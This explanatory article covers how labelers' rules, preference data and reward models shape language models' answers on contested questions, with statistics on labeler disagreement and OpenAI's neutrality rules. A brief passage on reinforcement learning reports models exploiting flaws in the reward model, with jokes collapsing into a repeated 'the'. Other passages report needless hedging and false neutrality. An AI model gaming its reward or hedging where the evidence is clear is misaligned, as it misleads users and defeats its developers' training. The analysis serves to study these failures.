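# Why language models give one confident answer to contested questions, and how they can be trained to report disagreement

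## How labelers' answers become a model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, and then on answers that people have written or compared. People paid to write or compare these answers are called labelers, though some companies call them annotators or reviewers. Their work shapes what a chatbot tells its users, including on contested questions, where informed people disagree because of values, taste, interpretation or unsettled evidence.

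In November 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also led AI at Tesla, complained that users forget about the labelers. Replying to a suggestion to ask an AI how to run the government, he wrote that language models basically work by imitating labelers' data, and that people should think of it as "asking the average data labeler" instead. Simon Willison's Weblog reproduces the post. *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, published by The Decoder, includes his example of "Mary from Ohio". Karpathy compared asking the AI to paying Mary $10 for her views on government, giving her 30 minutes and letting her do some research, provided she follows the company's 100 pages of labeling rules.

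Mary is a caricature, and Karpathy corrected some of it himself. Companies hire specialists for specialized subjects, such as physicians for medical questions. When Karpathy restated the claim in a February 2025 talk, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, he described the labeler behind the answer as "probably fairly highly skilled" and added that labelers now usually edit a draft that another model wrote instead of writing from scratch. He also had doubts about reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model no longer copies anyone's written answer.

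Expert labelers help more with factual questions than with contested ones. A physician knows far more about drug doses than most labelers do, but two physicians can differ about assisted dying just as any two labelers can. Training can't average a yes and a no into a paragraph of advice, so some part of the process has to determine which answer the user reads.

Often the user reads neither. On subjects that look political, models frequently reply that the question is debated, and Karpathy put this down to instructions that tell labelers to stay neutral. How often it happens depends on the model. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) covers six models and 107 issues from the Swedish election of that year. On 77 of the issues, at least half of GPT's responses were neutral or ambivalent. Grok and DeepSeek more often backed the proposition in front of them: purely supportive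 text made up the majority of their responses on 50 and 38 issues respectively. (Support here means agreement with the proposition as worded, and the propositions pointed in various political directions, so these counts do not place any model on the left or the right.)

Models express more opinions when asked direct questions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked directly took sides, and that on several topics they all took the same side. But every model changed its stance at least once after a simple rewording, and Mistral reversed its stance in 11 cases. Readers may still see bias in an answer with an even tone. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large user study of contentious issues in the United States, found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal.

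Models sometimes answer that a question is debated instead of picking a side, but this is also a trained answer, and it leaves out how many people hold each view and who they are. It fits an even split and a split of 95 to 5 equally well. Models can also give this kind of answer where there is no debate. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) suspected that this hedging came partly from their own instructions to labelers. They had told labelers to reward humility, so labelers may have favored answers that hedged, which would have trained the model to hedge too.

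### From internet text to a single reply

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather web pages, filter them and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 used a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and FineWeb, the public collection Karpathy uses as his example in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, contains about 15 trillion tokens. The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in any stretch of text. If it gives the actual next token a probability of 3 percent, a small change to its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, raises that probability to perhaps 4 percent and lowers others. After enough of these changes, the probabilities roughly match the patterns in the text.

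Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and does not yet answer questions. People on the web argue for and against almost everything, so the model still assigns some probability to each side of a dispute. These probabilities don't match the results of a poll, because someone who posts about traffic every day counts for much more than someone who never posts.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer. Developers adjust the parameters by the same procedure as before, but they replace the web pages with example conversations in which a labeler wrote the reply. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. Today's collections hold millions of conversations, mostly written by other models with some human editing. Karpathy gives the example of a request for the top five landmarks in Paris. If a labeler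 answered that exact prompt, the model's reply will probably resemble her list, which she may have compiled in 20 minutes of searching. If no labeler did, the model draws on what the web pages contained about Paris and arranges it the way labelers arrange such lists.

Recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one, so developers also collect preference comparisons, in which a labeler judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by asking labelers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields six comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine.

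People cannot judge every answer a model produces in the next stage of training. In Karpathy's simplified example, 1,000 updates, with 1,000 prompts in each and 1,000 attempts at each prompt, would need a billion human judgments. Developers therefore use the preference comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to stand in for the labelers. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for the sort of answer labelers preferred. That number doesn't record the labelers' reasons or who they were. The labeler making those comparisons may also be an AI, since much of the "human" feedback has become AI feedback, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

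In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its fine-tuned version. Developers also have to stop early, because the reward model only imitates human judgment and the model being trained learns to exploit its flaws. In Karpathy's account, jokes about pelicans get a little better for a few hundred updates and then collapse into repetitions of the word "the", to which the reward model gives top scores. He had already called the reward model "just a vibe check" in August 2024, in a post that Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes this method, direct preference optimization, as far simpler and cheaper.

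The comparison with Mary is less accurate after this stage, because the model tends to produce the answer she would choose from a pile, which may well be better than the one she would write. A newer stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, doesn't involve her at all. A program checks the answer to a math problem or runs the code, without using a model of human taste. According to Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, this had become a standard major stage by the end of 2025, and most of that year's progress in capability came from it. It does much less for contested questions, such as what a city ought to do with its streets, because they have no answer key for a program to check against. For those questions, developers still depend on the judgment of labelers, or of models that stand in for them.

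By the time a user types a question, the model's parameters no longer change. The model draws one token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. This process is called sampling, and Karpathy likens it to flipping a biased coin. Two users who ask the same question can get different replies, but each sees only one, with no sign of what else the model might have answered.

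### Disagreement and uncertainty

A model's replies can vary for two different reasons. One is uncertainty, which is a single answerer's doubt about which answer is correct. Karpathy made up a name, Orson Kovats, and asked an older model, Falcon 7B, who this was. The model first answered that Kovats was an American author and science fiction writer, then that he was a character from a 1950s television show, and then that he was a former minor league baseball player. No group of people believes that Kovats was a baseball player. The model had no information about him, and it sounded confident because the example answers to "who is" questions sound confident. More information would fix the problem, and so would answering "I don't know", which newer models have learned to do more often.

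The death penalty is a different sort of case. Two people may know the same facts about it, feel no doubt, and still give opposite answers. This kind of disagreement is a spread of answers across people, and more evidence may or may not reduce it.

A model can be uncertain when people agree, and certain that they disagree. It can say without hedging that Americans are divided over the death penalty, since few statements about public opinion are safer. An answer full of "perhaps" expresses doubt without telling the reader that anyone holds another view. Asking the same question many times and counting the replies can't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement by itself, because a model that has no idea and a model that has absorbed two firm, opposing opinions may both give answers that vary from one try to the next.

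### Ten labelers and a ban on cars

In an invented example, a company asks ten labelers whether a city should close its center to private cars. All ten have read the same material and are sure of their answers. Six favor yes, for cleaner air and safer streets. Four favor no, because shops need customers who drive and some residents cannot walk far. If the company asks the labelers to write answers, it gets six that say yes and four that say no. If it shows them one of each and asks which is better, the vote is again six to four.

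None of the four made a mistake, so the company has no error to correct. The split is evidence about the city's residents only if the ten labelers resemble them. It might also matter a good deal who the four are. Ouyang and colleagues conceded in 2022 that where labelers disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable", and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when the text affects that group in particular. If the four are the labelers who cannot walk far, the six-to-four split is a poor guide to what the answer should contain.

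If ten labelers split six to four on a question, the minority's answer can be lost as early as the collection of labels. A company that asks only one of them gets a yes or a no and doesn't learn that they disagree. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were judged by only one contractor each, to save money. A company that asks all ten may keep only the majority's answer. Written instructions can also hide the split, even when everyone's response is kept. Under a neutrality instruction, which tells labelers not to take sides on controversial subjects, all ten may write that the matter is debated, so the labels include neither the majority's answer nor the minority's.

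If all ten opinions instead reach the training data intact, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers that each argue one side and never mention the other labelers. The reward model then reduces the ten votes to one score per answer, with the yes answer scoring higher, and reinforcement learning makes the model give that answer more often, possibly much more often than six times in ten. Finally, when a reply is sampled, even a model that had kept the labelers' proportions exactly would show each user only one answer, more often a yes than a no, and the user would not learn from it that anyone had voted the other way.

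## Collecting labels: how often labelers disagree, and why

A company that collects labels on the car question has to decide how many people to ask, what answers to allow and what to keep afterwards.

The cheapest plan is to buy one label per item. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, did this for HelpSteer, a public dataset of scored chatbot answers, so nobody can tell whether a second person would have given the same score. For its successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked at least three people to score each answer, and two more when the first three were over two points apart in helpfulness on a five-point scale. They then kept only the scores from the three labelers who agreed most, and dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples where a wide gap remained. They ended up discarding about half of all annotations. They wanted a clean training signal, and some of their work cleared up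 real confusion about the guidelines, but they acknowledged that labelers can also differ because of individual preference.

Forcing labelers to choose one of two answers also hides indifference, because someone who finds both equally good has to pick one, and her pick looks just like a firm preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, let 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course answer "none", and about 20 percent of their labels expressed no preference. The same people also scored the same answers one at a time, from 1 to 5. The preference implied by their scores matched their direct choice only 60 percent of the time. The sets of disputed items from the two formats overlapped by only about 25 percent, so some disagreements come from how the question is asked.

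Finally, a company may collect every vote but store only the majority's answer, so a six-to-four vote looks the same as a ten-to-zero vote. The public versions of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a similar dataset, originally contained only combined labels. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues got the individual votes from the datasets' creators, released them and counted the disagreements.

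### How often labelers disagree

MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers. Four labelers, from a pool of 189, compared each pair and rated one answer slightly or significantly better, or called the two tied. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, counting those that Wang and colleagues dropped. Three to five labelers, from a pool of about 1,000, scored the two answers in each pair separately, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a labeler's two scores as her preference.

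They called a pair diverging if labelers disagreed about which answer was better, unless every labeler had at most a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent did. Some labelers significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

A pair counts as diverging even if only one labeler dissents, so these rates don't mean that opinion was evenly split. If nine people in ten preferred the same answer on every pair, a random panel of four would still include at least one vote for each answer about 34 percent of the time, and a panel of three would 27 percent of the time. The difference between the two datasets may therefore be partly due to panel size.

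Researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement between two labelers for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labelers each say yes to 60 percent of questions, at random. They will both say yes 36 percent of the time and both say no 16 percent of the time, so they will agree on 52 percent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 76 percent, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

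The correction for chance agreement can be large. For *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two annotators judged whether texts were relevant to various social distinctions. They agreed on 90.6 percent of the texts for age and 89.6 percent for body weight, but kappa was 0.81 for age and 0.69 for weight. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 50 percent agreement on age and 66 percent on weight.

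Zhang and colleagues used a version of kappa with quadratic weights, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. Two labelers with strong and opposite preferences therefore lower kappa far more than two who prefer the same response but disagree on whether it is "slightly" or "significantly" better. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are "fair" by Landis and Koch's widely used rule of thumb, two bands below "substantial", which starts at 0.61. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reports values from 0.09 to 0.94 across public datasets, so these two are low but not extreme.

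A higher kappa doesn't always mean better labels, either. For the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and discarded outlying labels. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the samples on which labelers' scores differed widely. Some of the overall increase came from better labeling, but the last step raised agreement only because it removed the samples with the most disagreement.

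### What they disagree about

To find out why labelers diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. As a check, three of them then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was just under 0.6, so they disagreed somewhat about the causes. The columns add up to more than 100 percent because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
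|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer took 356 words and the other 53, and labelers disagreed about which they preferred. Another request, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," was unclear. One answer described the database software in the first person, while the other acted as the server and displayed a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75 percent of the disagreements to individual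 taste or underspecified requests.

No category specifically covers politics or morals; the closest are safety and refusals. When one MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other offered methods, which is clearly a moral dispute. But in many of the disputes over refusals, both answers declined or corrected the user, so the labelers were choosing between ways of saying no.

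The prompts came largely from real users, who ask for recipes and explanations more often than for an opinion on abortion. A developer who reuses such data will learn a lot about how people differ over length and formatting but very little about how they differ on contested questions, so the data isn't evidence that people mostly agree about politics.

Even in a dataset full of contested questions, labelers' votes may reflect how an answer is written as well as their opinion on the question. If the answer in favor of closing the city center has 300 words and the answer against it has 50, some of the six yes votes may be for the longer answer's detail. Asking labelers for their reasons helps separate the two. OpenAI's CoVal dataset pairs value-sensitive prompts with criteria that participants wrote for what a model should do and avoid in each case.

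### Real disagreement or noise

Some labels may not reflect any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine opinions. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also make up preferences on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

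In PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as task confusion and one as a real but unsettled view. Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, and none of those four was a non-attitude. That is mildly reassuring for contested questions, but the coders considered the content when classifying each case, so the pattern is partly a result of their method.

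The second dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 prompts, deliberately including many borderline ones, from 0 (benign) to 100 (harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 71 percent of cases a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17 percent they differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

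Ghafouri and colleagues' most dramatic number, also from PluriHarms, is probably too high. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. According to the appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. They did this with all raters, with only the more consistent half, and with only the less consistent half. Compared with the verdicts from all raters, 17 of the 150 prompts flipped in the consistent half and 11 in the inconsistent half. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, is close to 18.6 percent, so filtering out the inconsistent raters probably flips about 11 percent of verdicts. The reported 13-point shift in average ratings has a similar problem, because it is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average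 by about half as much.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random batches of her ratings. A careful rater who judged every request by its danger, whatever its theme, could look as inconsistent as someone who guessed. The less consistent half of raters also tended to see less harm, so a developer who filters them out may be removing a more permissive view as well as careless ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

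Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, worry about the opposite mistake of discarding valid answers as noise. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963, and a Malaysian might reasonably accept either date. The researchers gave 20 Malaysians locally relevant prompts with three answers each. Three people judged each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79 percent, a majority accepted at least two of the answers, so keeping only one would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

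The 79 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The participants' written justifications are better evidence that the losing answers had merit, since some gave coherent local or practical reasons for them. The study does show that people who seem to disagree when forced to choose one answer may be willing to accept the same answers.

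Disagreement between raters isn't all noise, since knowing who a rater is helps a little to predict her ratings. Li and colleagues found that raters' traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in harm ratings, or 7 percent when the traits could interact. Much of the rest comes from the prompts, and what remains could be personal conviction or carelessness. Experts disagree too, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) traces their disagreement to the different frameworks and norms they bring to the work.

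A company can separate conviction from noise by asking the same labelers again. If the same six labelers favor the car ban a month later, the company has found a disagreement. If half of them have switched sides, the original split was partly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, which seems cheap for what it would reveal. But repetition won't always reveal that labelers are answering different questions, since one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean comforting may both be perfectly consistent.

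### How many labels a share needs

Even if all ten labelers stand by their votes, ten is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from the city's residents, the standard error of their 60 percent support is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10, or about 15 percentage points. Two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 30 to 90 percent, so the city could be firmly against the ban or overwhelmingly for it.

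Most datasets have far fewer labels per item. With five labels, the standard error is 22 points, and with three it is 28. If 60 percent of residents favor the ban, a majority of a five-person panel will oppose it about 32 percent of the time. A panel of three will include no one from a 20 percent minority about half the time. So a developer cannot learn from one to five labels how opinion divides on a single question, even if she keeps every vote. Cutting the standard error to 5 points takes about 96 labels.

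Such datasets are still good for estimating averages. The 39 percent figure for MultiPref comes from 10,000 pairs, so its sampling error is only about half a point. The datasets are less reliable for estimating how labelers would split on one particular pair.

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied the related problem of how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more labelers per item when testing models. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically ignore disagreement, partly because extra labels cost money. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that the usual three to five labelers per item are too few for reliable results and at least ten are necessary, though a test that uses only the majority's answer can use fewer labelers and more items. *How Many Ratings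 per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can be the better use of a fixed budget. Taking individual labelers' habits into account can raise the best number of responses per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), doing so raised it from 40 to 100 for one measure on a set of safety ratings. This research is about making comparisons between models repeatable rather than estimating a share, but it also favors asking more people about fewer items.

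PluriHarms has 15,000 ratings on only 150 prompts, about 100 each, so a 60 percent share on any one prompt has a standard error of about 5 points. The same number of ratings could have covered 3,000 prompts with five ratings each. The Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced, is a compromise between the two, with at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts. For a prompt with exactly ten, the share is no more precise than in the car ban example, which also had ten labelers.

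## Writing the labelers' instructions: what neutrality rules ask for and what they produce

Asking more labelers shows how opinion divides only if they can give their own opinions. Companies have reasons not to allow that. People of every political persuasion use the same chatbot, and talking to it can change their minds. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden after discussing politics with several language models. The effect reached two percentage points. The researchers had asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" but had not told them to persuade anyone.

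### OpenAI's rules from 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, OpenAI responded to users' complaints of political bias in ChatGPT with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It explained that labelers, whom OpenAI called "reviewers", rated possible answers to example prompts by following written guidelines. Some guidelines were specific, such as one against completing requests for illegal content. Others were more general, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI also told reviewers not to favor any political group, and called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. It couldn't write a rule for every question users might ask, so it described a few categories and relied on the model to generalize from the reviewers' ratings.

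The general rule leaves a lot open. It doesn't define "controversial", and a labeler can obey it by describing both sides, by remarking that people disagree, or by changing the subject. (OpenAI published a longer excerpt from its political guidelines alongside the post, so reviewers had more than seven words to go on.)

OpenAI later set out much fuller rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, addressed mostly to the models themselves. In February 2025, it announced a major update in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), stressing the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has separate rules for factual, personal and moral questions. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on the best scientific evidence. If she says she likes anchovy ice cream,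 it should chat and respect her taste. If she asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But the model should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

Where a topic has several significant views, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This comes closer to reporting how opinion divides than anything in the 2023 post, but it is hard to apply. A view can be popular but poorly supported, or the reverse, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to combine the two. It also doesn't say whose acceptance counts, and a city's residents, shopkeepers and transport researchers might all divide differently on the car question. That question also doesn't fit neatly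 into any of the three categories, because it combines a factual matter, whether closing the center would hurt shops, with a judgment about how much that should count.

In OpenAI's approved sample reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the case for an increase takes about 55 words and the case against about 65. The reply gives no figures for how many people or economists hold either view, so a reader can't tell whether the nearly equal space reflects nearly equal acceptance.

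Other samples from OpenAI show when a model may call a question complex. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, one approved reply calls it "a complex topic" and gives a sentence or two to each side. When a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, OpenAI counts it as a violation to begin "This is a complex question", because no valid opposing view exists and the model should avoid "false neutrality". The model therefore has to judge whether people really disagree before it uses such an opening.

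OpenAI doesn't consider refusing to discuss a polarizing subject neutral either, calling it "a form of agenda" that implicitly endorses the status quo. A labeler could have followed the 2023 rule, as OpenAI quoted it, by writing a polite refusal, but that refusal would be a mistake under the 2025 rules.

Neutrality is also only a default. If a user asks for a one-sided argument that cities should limit buildings to three stories, the model should write it. A developer who builds a service on OpenAI's models can have the model oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the people using the service may not know the developer has done this. In one approved sample, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model flips an imaginary coin and answers yes, so the user gets a stance that doesn't reflect anyone's opinion.

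OpenAI published a later version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed rules on style but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but they have to do so explicitly, and the model shouldn't guess from what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the rules shouldn't be read as a description of what users get.

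In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The older example about tall people has the same weakness. A developer needs more help with a question on which informed people split 85 to 15.

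Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. On divisive political issues, though, the practical default is much the same. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer its opinions, but also not to invent balance where the evidence is clear. In July 2025 President Trump also ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles that include "ideological neutrality".

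### Ten opinions and one paragraph

Suppose the company in the car example adopts a rule like OpenAI's from 2023. Its ten labelers keep their opinions, six for closing the center and four against, but they now all write roughly the same paragraph: the question is debated, supporters expect cleaner air and safer streets, and opponents worry about shops and about residents who cannot walk far. In preference comparisons, all ten now choose this paragraph over a plain yes, as the rule requires.

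The rule makes labelers agree much more often. If ten labelers split six to four, only 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree (15 pairs of supporters and six pairs of opponents). Under the rule, all 45 agree. A manager who tracked only agreement would conclude that the labels had become much better.

In fact they no longer depend on anyone's opinion. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to write a given paragraph, then

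P(paragraph | supporter) = P(paragraph | opponent)

and nobody can work out from the paragraph which of them wrote it. A panel that split nine to one would have produced the same ten labels. The six-to-four split has disappeared before training starts, and no later stage can recover it from these labels. The model may have read about public support for car bans during pretraining, but nothing in the labelers' examples encourages it to bring that up.

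The examples teach the model a template. Answers to prompts about car bans, abortion and taxes all note that the question is debated, give a few sentences to each side, and perhaps close with a line about weighing priorities. Because this form never varies with how people are actually split on a question, the model can only learn to associate it with the prompt's subject and wording. That would help explain why a model's answer sometimes describes a simple question as complex, and why a simple rewording can produce a one-sided answer to a contested question.

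The user of the finished model could get three different answers to the car question. A stance, such as "Yes, cleaner air and safer streets are worth the inconvenience," is useful to someone who wants a recommendation, but it leaves out the four labelers who voted no. The paragraph that calls the question debated includes both sets of reasons but not how many people hold each view. From a report with proportions, she might learn that in a survey of 1,000 residents, 60 percent favored closing the center, mostly for the air, and that many of the 40 percent who opposed it were worried about access for people who cannot walk far.

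A report of what proportion of people hold each view doesn't break the neutrality rule, because describing other people's opinions isn't taking a position. Labelers who follow the rule still rarely write such reports, since it doesn't ask for figures and a labeler has none unless she looks for a survey. Figures also go out of date and may come from a poor sample, and some readers will mistake the majority's view for the model's recommendation. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30 percent, they may think the model endorses 30 percent.

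A company can keep both the neutral answer and a record of the labelers' disagreement by collecting them separately. It would ask each labeler to write or choose the answer the guidelines call for, then ask for her own view, and store both. The second question takes little extra time, since she has already read the material.

### Testing Karpathy's explanation

Karpathy's view that the stock phrase comes from labelers' instructions fits the documents well. OpenAI told its reviewers to avoid taking positions and later published a sample reply that calls a contested policy complex. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had suspected that a different instruction, to reward humility, was making InstructGPT hedge.

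This evidence is still only an insider's testimony and company documents. It shows that OpenAI wanted neutral answers, and users often get them, but those answers may also have other causes. Pretraining text includes many newspaper and encyclopedia articles with phrases like "critics argue". Labelers might write cautiously about abortion even if nobody told them to. Companies can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's conversation. Fisher and colleagues note that Anthropic has used system prompts to keep models away from subjective political questions.

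A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would give the same prompts to two similar groups of labelers but give the neutrality rule to only one group. They would then train a copy of the same base model on each group's work. If the stock phrase appeared much more often in the copy trained under the rule, including on topics that neither group had covered, Karpathy would be right about the cause. If both copies used it about equally often, pretraining or the labelers' own caution would be the better explanation.

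The experiment would also need a version with models in place of the labelers, because models now do much of the grading. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was building on rule-based rewards and on Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. In both, developers write principles, and a model receives a prompt, one or more answers and the relevant principle. The model returns a score or a choice, which reinforcement learning uses in place of a labeler's judgment. Fisher and colleagues point out that developers could use such training to reward answers that avoid political questions altogether.

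Human labelers interpret rules differently and sometimes ignore them, so some disagreement gets into the data even when the rules discourage it. When a judge model is run ten times on the same rule, its judgments differ mostly by chance and don't represent the views of ten people. The exact wording of the rule therefore matters more than it does with human labelers.

Judge models may also be inclined toward neutral labels to begin with. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets as against abortion, in favor of it or neutral. Human labelers marked 67.5 percent of the tweets as against, while Mistral and Qwen each marked 43.9 percent and Zephyr marked 27.9 percent. All three models labeled too few tweets as against and too many as neutral, which makes a one-sided set of tweets look much more evenly divided.

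| Instruction to the model | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the tweet | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Same, with language about safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Same, as a "labeling function", not an assistant | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Same, with reasoning before the label | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

The table shows the share of tweets each model labeled as against abortion. None of the changes to the instructions fixed the problem, and the best result was still almost 14 points too low. Language about safety made Mistral worse and Qwen slightly better.

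Neutrality training may be why the models choose "neither" too often, but Kotte didn't isolate its effect. The models differ in both pretraining and later training, and a model that misses sarcasm or implied opinions would also choose "neither" too often. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and the result covers only one topic. The result is a good reason to check a judge model before trusting it with contested material, but it is weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

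A developer who wants to know whether a model preserves a split among labelers has to compare individual labels as well as overall percentages. In a separate task, Zephyr labeled 43.0 percent of tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels. But it missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out in the total.

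### How companies measure even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test built from about 500 prompts that the company wrote on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version uses the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion.

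A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, then checked each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political slant, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing to engage without a good reason. The judge gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias. When models showed bias, they usually gave a personal opinion, covered the issue one-sidedly or escalated the user's language.

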